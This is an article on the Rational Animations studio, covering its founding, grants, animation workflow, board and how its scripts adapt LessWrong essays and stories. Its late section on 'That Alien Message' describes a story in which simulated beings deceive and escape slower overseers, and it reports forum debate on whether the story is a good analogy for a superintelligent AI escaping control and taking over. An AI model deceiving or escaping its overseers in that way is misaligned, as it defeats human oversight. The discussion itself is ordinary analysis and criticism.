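# How Rational Animations makes its videos: team, animation style and scripts written with LessWrong authors

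## The first videos: two founders and one animator, 2021 to mid-2022

Rational Animations is a nonprofit studio that makes animated YouTube videos about AI safety (the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm), how to reason well, and the long-term future of humanity. Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini, a couple since 2016, started it in February 2021. Its staff work remotely. The US tax authority approved its charitable status in October 2024. When Ascani later advertised for new board members, the channel had 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views.

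Much of the channel's material comes from two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion forum and blog about reasoning and AI risk. Its best-known texts are the Sequences, a series of essays on rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009. Rationality here means forming accurate beliefs and acting in ways that serve one's goals, and much of the writing is about how people fail at both. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The two readerships overlap. Readers on both sites vote and comment on posts, and most of the criticism of the channel's scripts still on record from 2021 is in those comments.

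### A channel run by two people

Ascani posts on both forums as "Writer", an account he opened for the channel after following the two communities under other names for a few years. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, posted on 30 May 2021, Writer (2021) explained that he wrote the scripts, hence the name. He also read the narration, decided the channel's direction, advertised it, talked with subscribers and did everything else except the animation and graphics. A colleague he called only "the animator" handled those. This was presumably Biancini, since the channel had two founders and Ascani drew nothing himself.

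They already had $30,000 for the channel from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which lists the grant in *May 2021* (2021). Ascani meant to spend it on the animator's equipment, six months of salary and a new narrator, and possibly on advertising, though his YouTube ads so far had disappointed him.

Ascani asked readers to treat the first three videos as trials. One explained Bitcoin, and the other two covered well-known errors of judgement. These were the halo effect, which leads people to assume that good-looking people have unrelated virtues, and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long work will take. The channel also still showed videos that Ascani had made in Minecraft as a teenager, including one of a working artificial neuron he had built at 17. One forum reader found the old videos confusing next to the new ones, and the animator had told Ascani much the same. Ascani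 replied that the neuron was "utterly brilliant" and that most of his current audience had come from the old videos. He later hid the weaker of two Minecraft videos about digital circuits.

Writer planned to post relevant videos on the forums with their scripts, or with an article better suited to forum readers. He also wanted to animate texts from LessWrong, old or new, and invited suggestions. He would credit the authors he adapted but never urge viewers to join LessWrong, and he would stop linking to the forums if the channel became big. He wanted to avoid an "Eternal September", old internet slang for a flood of newcomers that permanently changes a community.

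The first serious objection to a script came a week later. The fourth video, *If You Want to Find Truth You Need to Step Into Cringe*, argued that anyone honestly seeking the truth must at some point accept looking embarrassing. A reader posting as michaelchen liked the animation but pointed out that the video's only evidence was how embarrassing it is to admit to being a "weeaboo", someone obsessed with Japanese culture, which is a fact about oneself rather than a truth about the outside world. michaelchen asked whether anyone reviewed the scripts before production and recommended finding reviewers both inside and outside the two communities. Writer replied that he had changed the titles of the first two videos, but he didn't answer the question about reviewers.

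### The longtermism video and its critics

It came back with the next video, an introduction to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously. Ascani wrote the script. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety on his own channel, narrated for the first time.

The script drew on a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that every second of delay in settling space forgoes an astronomical number of lives, and that preventing a catastrophe matters even more than avoiding delay. It cited "a 16% probability of human extinction" as the estimate of another philosopher, Toby Ord. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that Ord's one in six applies only to this century, and Ascani added a clarification to the video's description. A second reader explained that the clarification was also wrong, because Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe,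 which includes an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. Ascani then pasted in better wording that the second reader had drafted.

The same reader found another slip. Some people believe that only those who exist now, or who will exist anyway, count morally. The script said that for them, the whole value of reducing existential risk lies in the chance of extremely long and fulfilling lives. The reader objected that they also have a much more ordinary reason to care, because a catastrophe could kill eight billion people. The reader didn't think any of these slips were critical, but took them as a sign that Ascani should show his scripts to a few more people.

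One complaint concerned the adaptation more than the fact-checking. The script repeated, without a derivation, Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth as much as advancing technology by 10 million years. A viewer paused the video to work one out: if civilisation lasts a billion years and reaches full size quickly, one per cent of its value is about 10 million years' worth. The viewer then looked up the paper and found the claim perfectly intuitive there, because Bostrom had just mentioned that galaxies last for billions of years, a remark Ascani had cut from the script.

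Other commenters worried more about the whole project than about this script. One had felt unable to trust the earlier videos and could not tell from watching them whether they were based on real science. They suggested that Ascani ask what kind of people each video attracts, which of them will end up in effective altruism, and whether the movement wants them, then ask the same about the people it puts off. Under the introductory post, michaelchen had already quoted a warning by Ben Todd, a prominent figure in the movement, that mass outreach is hard to reverse because a bad first message can stick for years. Another reader would not show the longtermism video to newcomers because they didn't think it was good enough.

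Ascani took this last remark as a claim that the video did harm. He asked whether it really did, and wrote that the channel should go if it was harmful enough. The reader backed down and said they had no strong opinion on that. Ascani was less willing to concede on style. When a critic argued that beginners would find Bostrom's gigantic numbers either dubious or dull, he answered that a YouTube video should be as far from boring as correctness allows, and that he would accept more criticism in return for more engagement. He saw a tension between safety and engagement and did not claim to have worked out how to combine them. He conceded much more to the commenter who distrusted the early videos, saying that he had botched their presentation and that this was the most useful criticism so far.

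The changes that followed were mostly to the channel's presentation. Ascani replaced the thumbnails that looked like clickbait and removed effective altruism from the channel's description, planning to mention the movement as little as possible for the time being. To get scripts reviewed, he said he would consider posting them on the forums before production, and he joined a Slack workspace where people doing similar work traded feedback. After a reader recommended the press team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, he said he would send it scripts. It is hard to tell how much of this he carried out, as the video posts for his next big project list no reviewers.

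### Grabby aliens

That project was a pair of explainers on a March 2021 paper by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors. Hanson uses "grabby" to describe civilisations that expand at a fraction of the speed of light, visibly change whatever they occupy, and last a long time. The paper is mathematical, and the first script is a fairly typical example of how Ascani explained such material.

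After a short definition, he set the aliens aside and asked why humans are so early. Life on any planet has to pass several very improbable "hard steps", such as the first self-replicating molecule, before it produces a civilisation. He compared this with cancer, where a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations and almost no cell gets them all. When the formula came on screen, he told viewers they needed to understand only two of its terms: the number of hard steps and the maximum lifetime of the planets that can support advanced life. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear on Earth, which suggests 12.5 steps, while Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests 3.9. He settled on six.

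Then he read values off Hanson's chart. With six steps and planets that last 10 billion years, humanity is among the first 10% of all the civilisations that will ever arise. With ten steps and 10 trillion years, the share drops below one in a hundred billion billion. He introduced grabby aliens only after this, to explain why humanity is so early. If they fill the universe fairly soon, no civilisation can arise late, so any civilisation still confined to its home planet will find itself early, as we do.

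The second script covered the model in more detail. The chance that a grabby civilisation has appeared in a given volume of space by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *k* reflects how readily such civilisations arise and *n* is roughly the number of hard steps. Ascani explained that a simulation scatters possible origins at random through space, draws their dates from this formula, deletes every origin that an earlier civilisation would have reached first, and lets the rest expand until they meet. He ended with his own gut feeling that grabby aliens had a decent chance of being real.

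Ascani posted both scripts on the forums. The first differed slightly from the recording because some phrasing had changed during narration, and he later edited it to match.

Ascani credited Hanson with the model, but did not credit him in either post with writing or checking the script. After the release, Ascani thanked Hanson on LessWrong for a Twitter endorsement that had increased the video's views, and amended the video's description after an exchange about the date of one of Hanson's earlier papers. LessWrong's moderators added the first script to the site's curated selection. The moderator who announced this had failed to get into some of Hanson's own posts on the subject, but understood it after watching the video. On the EA Forum, Writer tried to find out why people liked this video more than the others. One viewer credited the cute dog aliens and a level of detail that suited relaxing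 after work.

The sharpest criticism came in LessWrong's later review of its 2021 posts. One reader thought the video was lovely and faithful to the paper, but voted against honouring it because they considered the paper deeply flawed. Hanson's argument treats humanity as a random draw from all past and future civilisations, and the reader saw no good grounds for that assumption, which the script repeated without challenge. As a reviewer, Hanson could confirm that Ascani had understood the model, but he was poorly placed to question it.

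### A script with its source authors in the room

*The most important century* (Barnett, 2022), the script for the third big explainer, adapted a series of posts by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most consequential in history. The script went up on the EA Forum on 24 July 2022, and the video was titled *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)*.

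Ascani listed the credits above the script. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, had written most of the text. Karnofsky, who wrote the series, had reviewed it and suggested changes. Ajeya Cotra, whose report on when transformative AI might arrive takes up part of the video, had written several paragraphs during the feedback process, though Ascani did not specify which. Ascani himself had made light edits and additions. Karnofsky and Cotra both did much more on the script before release than Hanson had done.

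Barnett also added material that Karnofsky's original posts lack. The script opens with Isaac Asimov's catalogue of inventions, in which 553 of 694 pages deal with the years since 1500. To explain hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, it uses a pile of gold that starts the day as a single piece. The pile doubles after twelve hours, again after six, then after three, and by midnight it would be infinite. The script then uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that copies people as a substitute for AI, so that viewers can work out what unlimited skilled labour would do to an economy before they have to form an opinion about computers. Where the forum version recommends a video on Robert Miles's channel, it has square brackets around Miles's name and the word "his", evidently because Miles had said "my" when he read the script aloud for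 the recording.

Ascani depended on source authors being willing to review scripts, and still had nobody whose job was to check facts. In September 2022, *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (Writer, 2022) invited outsiders to submit scripts. When a commenter brought up the size of the prize, Writer acknowledged that he was spending much less on scripts than on animation, and expected that to continue as the team grew. He wanted more scriptwriters first and at least one fact-checker later.

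## The animation team and the look of the videos, 2022 to 2026

In the September 2022 post that opened the script contest, Writer told entrants that one person had animated every video on the channel so far. Writer had just hired nine animators and had enough money to commission outside studios as well, and he promised much better animation, music and sound design. He also wanted a wider range of scripts than the narrated explainers that the channel had published until then. He invited short stories and even an anime episode, and he was considering the most popular fiction on both forums.

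Some of the money probably came from a grant made four months earlier. Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations*, an entry in a database of grants, lists $400,000 in May 2022 for animated videos explaining rationality and effective altruism to a broader audience, but does not name the funder. The sum was about thirteen times the $30,000 the founders had raised in 2021.

One commenter, William Kiely, doubted that animation was the right place to spend the money and thought the script mattered more. Rational Animations and Kurzgesagt, a far larger educational channel, had both made videos promoting *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism. Kiely judged the Rational Animations video significantly better because of its script, although Kurzgesagt presumably had a much bigger animation team. Writer replied that the share spent on scripts would soon rise again, though not drastically.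 Kiely was already a committed reader of the forum, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether better animation would attract newcomers.

Rational Animations' next video, *How to take over the universe (in three easy steps)*, came out on 18 October 2022. It is based on a paper by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong about spreading through the universe with a small part of the Solar System's resources, and the narrator addresses the viewer as a customer who wants to do that. The forum post with the script, *How to take over the universe in three easy steps*, describes it as "our highest-quality video so far". Some of the new animators presumably worked on it, though a month would have been very little time to make all of it.

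### From storyboard to finished shot

According to their published CVs, Grey Colson joined the studio in August 2022, straight after a degree in animation, and Ethan DeBoer worked there from June 2023 to March 2026 as an animator, storyboard artist and director. Colson was probably part of the new intake.

An artist turns the script into a storyboard, a sequence of drawings that plans each shot. DeBoer made storyboards in Storyboard Pro, a program from Toon Boom, which also makes Harmony, the studio's main animation software. Changes still take little work at this point because nobody has animated anything. Artists also decide how the characters and settings will look, in a stage the studio calls visual development.

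Characters that move a lot may then need a rig, a digital puppet that animators can pose without redrawing. Colson built rigs and updated them for use on several projects. A rig takes time to make, so it is most useful when a character returns in later videos. Animators can also draw each pose by hand, which is slower but lets them draw shapes that a rig can't make. DeBoer did hand-drawn animation for the studio in Harmony, after two and a half years of animating rigs for television comedies such as *Koala Man*.

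As an animation director, DeBoer also gave other animators notes on their shots and directed the art and animation style of individual videos and YouTube Shorts. DeBoer also had to keep the style and pacing consistent, which is harder when several people work from home on different shots of the same video.

The last visual step is compositing, in which an artist combines characters, backgrounds and effects into the finished shot. Colson does this in Adobe After Effects and helps finish the video for upload. Narration, music and sound effects also have to go in before release.

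In 2021 Ascani could settle most questions about a video with one colleague, who was also his partner. Later, Colson was one of three production managers who set deadlines, assigned work and kept track of current and future videos. In May 2025 Colson also became technical director and helped to make guides and video tutorials on Harmony for the animators. Since April 2026 Colson has been senior compositing lead.

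By April 2025 the channel's description called its makers a "fully remote international team of about 40 artists, writers, and tech dorks" (reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats*, 2025). They cannot all have been working full time. Colson also had a job as a rig artist at the studio Princess Bento from January to May 2025, and DeBoer animated for another company, Flashgitz, until March 2024.

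### Narrators, dogs and cats

The larger team's videos looked and sounded better than the older ones. Some time after the October 2022 release, an EA Forum reader wrote that the studio now had the people, money and experience to make high-quality videos and should work next on a more consistent brand.

The reader's main concern was the narration. Ascani had narrated the first videos, and Robert Miles took over for the longtermism video in 2021. The reader found the videos without Miles jarring. Some had "a guy with an accent and a bad mic", presumably Ascani, and others had an overly cheerful American who sounded like a radio announcer. The reader could have tolerated an accent or a bad microphone alone, but found the narrator with both hard to understand. The reader advised the studio to make those videos private or remake them.

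The reader's reasoning was that educational channels often take off when viewers connect with a likeable presenter, and the reader pointed to comments in which viewers mention how excited the presenter became. Viewers can form this connection without seeing a face. 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel, and Wendover Productions, which covers subjects such as transport, usually show only graphics, but each has a regular narrator. An animated channel that changes narrators gives its viewers less to become attached to.

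The reader was less sure about the dogs and cats that appear throughout the videos, and suggested that the studio might drop them. Of the eight videos from the previous year, only the three least viewed had dogs or cats in the thumbnail. Eight videos on different subjects are too few to show that the animals caused the difference. The reader recommended preparing several thumbnails for each video and testing them against one another.

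The reader's own reaction to the animals depended on how well they fitted the rest of the picture. In a video about Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, the reader found them off-putting and wondered whether a child had drawn them. In *How to take over the universe* they were fine, because they were subtle and the animation felt cohesive, so the complaint seems to be more about art direction than about the animals themselves. Other viewers had liked the animals from the start, including the one who praised the "cute dog aliens" in the first grabby aliens video. The studio evidently stayed fond of dogs, since the 2025 channel description that vidIQ reproduces lists them first among the things the team are fans of, ahead of stories and animation.

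The team also animated fiction. *The King and the Golem*, which Rational Animations released on 8 November 2024, adapts a short story by Richard Ngo with almost no changes to the text. In an explainer, the animators can choose whatever image makes an idea clear and change it from one sentence to the next, but a story like this one needs characters and a setting that stay recognisable throughout.

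### Grants and outside clients

The studio's main known funder is Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's grant-maker, which first supported it in May 2023 with two grants totalling $285,000 for animation costs. Open Philanthropy had invited applications from projects meant to get more people working to prevent global catastrophes. Ascani had decided two years earlier never to urge viewers to join LessWrong, so the videos would have to serve this aim indirectly, by interesting people in the risks.

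A much larger grant followed in February 2024, and its recorded size has changed twice. Open Philanthropy originally announced €2,740,000 (about $2.98 million) over two years. *Rational Animations*, an entry published by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists €1,370,000 (about $1.5 million) and notes that the amount was updated in January 2025. A later version of the entry, copied by Longterm Wiki, lists €1,379,162 and an update in October 2025. The second change added exactly $10,000 to the dollar amount.

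The January 2025 figure is exactly half the original, so the funder may have withdrawn the second year's money or paid it another way. It could have made a separate grant to the American charity, which had obtained its tax exemption three months earlier, but there is little sign of one. Longterm Wiki lists no such grant, and PlainCharity, a site that summarises tax records, gives the charity's revenue as only $128,000 and its assets as $101,000, though those figures may come from a filing made too early to include the money. No explanation for the reduction is on record.

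Even the reduced grant is far more than the channel could earn from advertising. Spread over two years, it comes to about $63,000 a month, while vidIQ estimated the channel's earnings in April 2025 at between $454 and $1,400 a month. Split among a team of 40, the grant would still have been less than $1,600 a month each, so the studio must have had other income or employed many of its team part time. Kurzgesagt, which Kiely thought Rational Animations had outdone on script alone, received at least $7.3 million from Open Philanthropy in three grants between December 2021 and May 2023.

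In 2024 the studio also began to look for paying clients. Writer announced on the EA Forum that it would take on whole outside projects or help with any single stage. It offered production management, storyboarding, visual development, animation, editing and compositing, and would also write stories, screenplays or explainers of people's research. When a reader asked whether it would concentrate on work for other studios, industrial projects or altruistic causes, Writer answered that it was not committing to any niche for now.

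### The board

The charity's board has three members. Ascani is president and treasurer, Kristy Steffens is secretary, and Michela Biancini holds the third seat. All three are employees, and Ascani and Biancini are a couple. In a notice seeking new members, Ascani called this "not ideal" and asked for at least two people who neither worked for the studio nor expected to. He wanted them to handle decisions in which the staff have a conflict of interest, especially staff pay, and to add their judgement on strategy.

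With two new members, the three employees would still have a majority on most questions. But directors must stand aside from decisions on staff pay when they have a conflict of interest, so the new members could make those decisions without the employees. The new members would also approve the general strategy and important policies and review the studio's performance. Ascani expected the role to take 10 to 30 hours a year, mostly in quarterly online meetings. The position is unpaid and has a renewable one-year term, and the studio insures directors against claims arising from their service.

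Ascani listed experience with AI safety, effective altruism, media production or nonprofits as strong signals of a good candidate. Someone could therefore have no salary from the studio and still come from the same small community as its funder and many of the writers whose work it adapts. Such a person would avoid the conflict over salaries but might be less likely to question the studio's choice of subjects.

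Ascani wrote the notice when the channel had 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views, so it must date from between April 2025 and August 2026. vidIQ counted 351,000 subscribers and 22.9 million views on 21 April 2025, and OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* listed 470,000 and 34.2 million by 17 August 2026. Steady growth between those dates would put the notice in about May 2026, but growth was not steady. The channel was getting roughly 10,000 views a day in April 2025 and would have needed about two and a half years to reach 32 million at that rate. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point, and the notice could easily be several months older. Ascani has not updated it to say that anyone joined, and it remains unclear whether the board has any independent members.

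## Adapting stories and essays by LessWrong authors, 2022 to 2024

### The script contest

Ascani opened a script contest on 15 September 2022, offering $5,000 for a script of up to 2,500 words on a subject relevant to the long-term future. The channel would also animate the winning scripts and credit the winners, who might get jobs as scriptwriters. Anyone could instead suggest an existing text, and he would pay $500 if the channel used it without changes. He would pay nothing for a text he was already considering, which ruled out the most popular fiction on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

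He ranked the qualities of a good script by importance. Sources for every claim came first, perhaps because a viewer in 2021 could not tell whether the early videos had any real science behind them. Next, he wanted writers to focus on the few points that are enough to understand a subject, and to explain instead of simplifying, for "a really smart audience that is ignorant about the topic". Stories, concrete details and a strong opening ranked lower. His priorities seem to have shifted since 2021, when he was willing to accept more criticism in return for more engagement.

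William Kiely thought scripts deserved more of the budget and that the $5,000 prize was too small. An entrant with a one-in-ten chance of winning could expect only $500 on average for researching and writing a whole video. Ascani had also reserved the right to award no prizes, so even the best entrant might earn nothing. Kiely suggested making the prize two or three times as large and guaranteeing an award for the best script. Ascani shared the worry about expected earnings but thought the video and the possible job partly made up for it. He left the prizes unchanged while he waited to see what entries came in.

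Ascani later removed the deadline. By 28 November he had read every submission but had not chosen a winner, and he was still undecided about some. He sent feedback to the few entrants whose scripts he thought could meet his standard with easy improvements. The philosopher Richard Y Chappell posted a complete script on utilitarianism in the comments and offered to put any resulting video on the front page of utilitarianism.net, but Ascani announced no such video between June 2023 and February 2025. In October 2023 Ascani told a reader that there was one winner, whom he would name when the video came out, and that someone else had claimed a bonus prize.

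Allen Liu almost certainly won the contest. Twenty months after it opened, Liu and Writer's *S-Risks* (2024) presented Liu's script about risks of astronomical suffering as a winning entry. Liu was the main writer, the studio's other writers gave feedback, and the outside reviewers included people who wrote several of the works Liu cites. The script follows Ascani's first rule closely. It has seven footnotes, and even a passing comparison with wearing a seatbelt has a source for the risk of dying in a car crash. The studio had already released two other videos by Liu, including one, posted by Liu and Writer in November 2023, about copying a brain into a computer, so it presumably hired Liu as well as awarding the prize.

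Liu's entry was an explainer, although Ascani had also invited short stories. Most of the stories the studio animated in these years were ones their authors had already published.

### Keeping the original text

At first, Ascani chose source texts using a big spreadsheet in which he guessed each one's impact, popularity and ease of adaptation. Around the summer of 2023, he also began listing AI safety topics that the channel should cover first, since some build on others.

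Ascani's rule was to declare any changes to a text in the forum post linking to the new video. Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* and *The Power of Intelligence* needed no such declaration because the videos narrate them word for word. The first is about creatures who care deeply about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size but can't state the rule that makes a size correct. The narration adds no explanation of the story. Ascani invited viewers to debate it on Discord and asked anyone who already understood it not to spoil it for the others.

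*The Goddess of Everything Else* (2023) probably belongs with these two. It is based on a 2015 story of the same name by Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers on both forums. In the story, the Goddess of Cancer commands living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer, and her rival gradually persuades them that cooperation serves the same ends. Ascani mentioned no changes to the story when he posted the video in July 2023, and its credits name Alexander as the writer and list no adapter.

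Even with a fixed text, the studio could choose how to divide the story among performers, and its artists could add meaning of their own. Robert Miles narrates, Liv Boeree voices both goddesses, and two other actors speak for the cells, animals and humans. One viewer noticed that the Goddess of Everything Else first looks like a simple multicellular organism, then an animal, then a human and finally the stars, while the Goddess of Cancer stays the same.

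It is less clear how Ascani obtained permission. He credited Alexander in the forum post and the video's description but didn't mention permission in either. The description also thanks a patron called Scott Alexander, who may or may not be the author, but a patron's support would not show that he had licensed the story. Ascani met Yudkowsky at Manifest, a forecasting conference, and they agreed that Yudkowsky would join the studio's private Discord server and "dump some thoughts" there for its writers to turn into scripts. Ascani invited every AI safety organisation to do the same.

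*The Parable of the Dagger*, another text by Yudkowsky, came out two weeks after Alexander's story. A jester sets the king a logic puzzle about inscriptions on boxes, and the king later makes the jester's life depend on a similar one. In the video post, *The Parable of the Dagger* (2023), Ascani explained that the studio had deleted dialogue tags such as "replied" and "said" because viewers can see who is speaking. He left in one tag, "cried the jester in horror", because he wanted to change the originals as little as possible and thought it would show viewers that the story came from something they could read. He wasn't sure afterwards that this was the right decision.

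The studio also added a short closing scene without narration to the parable, because Ascani thought the video would be "way too sad without it". An on-screen message then directed viewers to readthesequences.com, which hosts Yudkowsky's essays. Ascani chose that site over LessWrong, in keeping with his 2021 decision not to send many newcomers to the forum.

One viewer who had read the parable still couldn't follow the jester's puzzle in the video. It lasts less than a minute and a half, so viewers who don't pause have less time than readers to think about each inscription. The viewer suggested drawing the inscriptions as pictograms instead of long sentences. Ascani replied that people could understand the story without solving the first puzzle, and recommended watching the video once without pausing and then again with pauses. This doesn't fully address the suggestion, because the artists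 could have drawn pictograms without changing the narration.

For *The King and the Golem* in November 2024, the studio again removed only some dialogue tags. This time the narrator begins by reading out the title and the words "written by Richard Ngo", so viewers don't need a leftover tag to tell that the story came from elsewhere. Six months earlier, a commenter on the contest post had recommended Ngo's fiction, though their favourite was *Succession*. Ascani didn't reply to the comment, and the studio may already have been working on the video.

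### Changing the text with the author's approval

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* needed more editing, mainly because the original refers to many other articles that YouTube viewers would not have read. The studio changed some of the wording, and Yudkowsky approved the changes. The text is about an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which grants wishes by altering the probability of events. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and the device blows up the building, throwing her body clear.

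Ascani presented the video, released in September 2023, as the start of a series on outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI a goal that matches what people want. In a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky complains that people misrepresent the text as a claim that a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. He says that the example isn't about an AI, and that his point is that human values are complex, which matters for what one would have to make an AI want. Ascani's use of the text is compatible with that, but a viewer who sees the story in a series about AI could easily make the mistake Yudkowsky describes. The new setting probably affects how people understand the story more than the edits do.

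By 2024 the studio was also commissioning scripts that retold a source in new words. Writer explained in *How people stopped dying from diarrhea so much* (2024) that Benjamin Hilton had adapted part of a career guide by Benjamin Todd for a video made with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement.

### Rewriting *That Alien Message*

The studio changed *That Alien Message* more than any other Yudkowsky story it adapted. People on Earth see the stars flicker, decode the pattern and discover that they live in a simulation run by much slower and less intelligent aliens, whom they eventually outwit. Arthur Frost, who was also writing a screenplay about AI for the studio with Jamie Wahls, wrote the new version, and Yudkowsky reviewed it. In the video post of 7 September 2024, Ascani named Frost, warned readers that the text was significantly different and included the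 whole script. He had described the edits to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in a single sentence, and he did not list the changes in either case.

Yudkowsky opens *That Alien Message* (2008) like a thought experiment. Gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140, schools teach calculus in sixth grade, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. Frost keeps only the last of these details. His narrator calls the people "a fair bit smarter" and then introduces Einstein as a character with the line "In fact, here he is now." Einstein is out at night with a friend when the stars begin to flicker. A note in square brackets tells the artists to make the stars brighten and dim once a second while "the two people on the hill" look at each other in confusion. The narrator never mentions the hill, so the artists would know about it only from the note.

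Frost also makes the story chattier. The narrator says that everyone panics, then admits to kidding, because these people are smarter than us and try to work out what is going on. The narrator repeats the joke ten years later in the story, claiming that the world has forgotten the stars. Yudkowsky's humour is drier. His careful thinkers doubt on their blogs that the flickering is a message, since they would have used "a big flashlight", a detail Frost leaves out while keeping the doubt.

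Frost cuts much more from the decoding. Yudkowsky gives the evidence in numbers: 12 of the first 16 flickers are bright, only 7 of the first 32 differ from the next 32, and from the 16,385th onwards the message approximately repeats. Frost leaves the artists to show most of this. He asks for a "slow zoom out" to show the repetition, as one line of code becomes two with only a few differences between them. Yudkowsky specifies a way of encoding whole numbers from −64 to 191, while Frost's narrator explains only that the senders "do binary slightly differently to us", and Frost suggests in a note that the artists show someone gesturing at a diagram. Several notes contain "probably" or "perhaps", which gave the artists room for better ideas. All seven notes are in the first of the script's four parts, so the artists had only the narration to work from for the rest, including the five-dimensional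 aliens with tentacles.

Frost also cut a clue. In the 2008 story, neighbouring groups of bits resemble each other more along the rows than down the columns, which would be odd in an ordinary flat picture. It makes more sense once the physicists propose a five-dimensional space in which three dimensions behave differently from the other two. Frost keeps the five dimensions but not the asymmetry, so viewers have to accept the physicists' proposal without this evidence.

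The arithmetic he keeps is sound. Each grid has 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in every cell, or 4,194,304 bits. At one bit every 1.005 seconds, a grid takes about 4.2 million seconds, or 48.8 days, to arrive, which fits the narrator's "about one and a half months". Four grids contain 16.8 million bits, and the script has "about sixteen million".

After the seventh grid, Yudkowsky interrupts the 2008 story for several hundred words to state its moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. A superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from finite data, but thinks it lies far beyond anything his fictional scientists achieve. To approach that limit, a reasoner would have to consider every hypothesis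 a computer could express, favour the simpler ones and update them all on each new observation. In April 2023, a LessWrong post investigated whether a superintelligence really could deduce general relativity from the apple.

Frost removes the apple and most of the essay. He moves the limit on learning into the story, where old people explain to children how four grids were enough, but he oversimplifies it. Yudkowsky wrote that one more bit "cannot be expected to" eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. In the script, every bit can "at most halve your uncertainty", which is true only on average. If theories with 99% of the probability all predict a dim star and the star brightens instead, a single bit has eliminated all of them.

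Frost also adds a passage on how Einstein had to wait years for an eclipse to test relativity, using mathematics "invented a hundred years earlier". Bernhard Riemann set out the necessary geometry in 1854, about sixty years before Einstein used it. Yudkowsky either missed both slips in his review or didn't think them worth correcting.

Without the essay, Frost needed another transition from the decoding to the escape. His narrator proposes, "Let's put ourselves in their shoes", and from then on says "we" instead of "they". Yudkowsky makes the same switch in his second half, but Frost gives the humans a clearer motive. In Frost's script, the aliens could turn off the simulation on purpose, so humanity is in danger as long as it stays inside. Yudkowsky's humans worry about crashing the simulation by accident, and he gives little explanation of why they plan to escape. At the end, they pay "some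 unsuspecting schmuck" to mix the contents of vials that arrive in the mail, whereas Frost's humans send emails that seem to come from one alien to another.

The humans' speed advantage is also smaller in Frost's version, though still more than enough for the plot. In the 2008 story, they live through half a billion years in three alien days, or about 1,900 years per alien second. Frost equates a million years with 167 minutes of alien video, or about 100 years per second.

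In Yudkowsky's original, this world has no AI of its own because the hardware melts whenever someone tries to build a powerful one. He admitted that he needed this only to keep human characters in the story. Frost cut this explanation and every other mention of AI. One LessWrong reader then asked what the humans' long cryonic sleep contributes to the metaphor, and another had to go back to the original to explain that some details only serve to make the world coherent. A third still assumed that the video was about AI risk and was terrified.

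How closely a script followed its source seems to have made little difference to its score on LessWrong. On Writer's profile there, *That Alien Message*, one of the most heavily rewritten adaptations, has 144 points, and *The Goddess of Everything Else*, one of the most faithful, has 142. *The Parable of the Dagger* received 20.

### Is the story a good analogy for AI?

On the EA Forum, a commenter called titotal described Writer's *That Alien Message* (2024) as "a really fun short story, and a really bad analogy for AI risk". titotal argued that the humans in the story have a whole universe to compute and experiment in, while an AI has only the computers that people give it. Humanity as a whole will tend to have more computing power than the AI until the AI has taken over part of the world. titotal therefore thought it misleading to imagine an AI with thousands of years for experiments,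 since that partial takeover is a large part of the difficulty of taking over.

titotal also thought the humans learn too much from too little. They infer that the aliens reproduce asexually after watching them handle a rock, although countless kinds of creature could do that, and a five-dimensional world would not even have our chemical elements. And the aliens in the story have never dealt with a simulated civilisation before. People will have met many weaker AIs before a very capable one appears, and other AIs will exist beside it, so there is a better chance of a warning.

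mako yass replied that the differences were worth discussing but didn't make the analogy bad. In mako yass's view, a story is useful for testing and improving a general model, which people can then use to make predictions in situations unlike the story. Nobody should reason by finding the story that most resembles the present and acting as if it were happening again, mako yass thought. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with titotal that the analogy was poor, but still found the story a fairly reasonable way to see why AIs far more intelligent than humans would threaten humanity's existence if their goals were wrong and people had no other serious countermeasures.

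Frost's rewriting makes the second objection stronger because it keeps the scientists' guess about how the aliens reproduce but leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. titotal quoted a paragraph of the new script in which scientists work out "paradigms of biology and evolution in five-dimensional space" and then settle on asexual reproduction as the most likely theory. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the scientists reach the same conclusion while trying to explain how creatures so stupid could have built a technological civilisation. Asexual reproduction with occasional exchanges of brain content seems to them the most plausible way. This is still a bold guess, but it doesn't rest only on how the aliens handle a rock.

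The first objection applies to both versions, but it matters less to Yudkowsky's argument, which was about how much the evidence could reveal in principle. Who has more computers hardly affects that argument. Frost's viewers mainly see a plan to deceive and escape from less intelligent beings, and whether it would work depends heavily on computing power and time. Even with the slower clock in the new script, the humans have a million years to prepare. Frost did not address the third objection, since the aliens in his script have no more experience of simulated minds than they had in the 2008 version.

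## Writing and correcting original scripts, 2023 to 2026

### The writers

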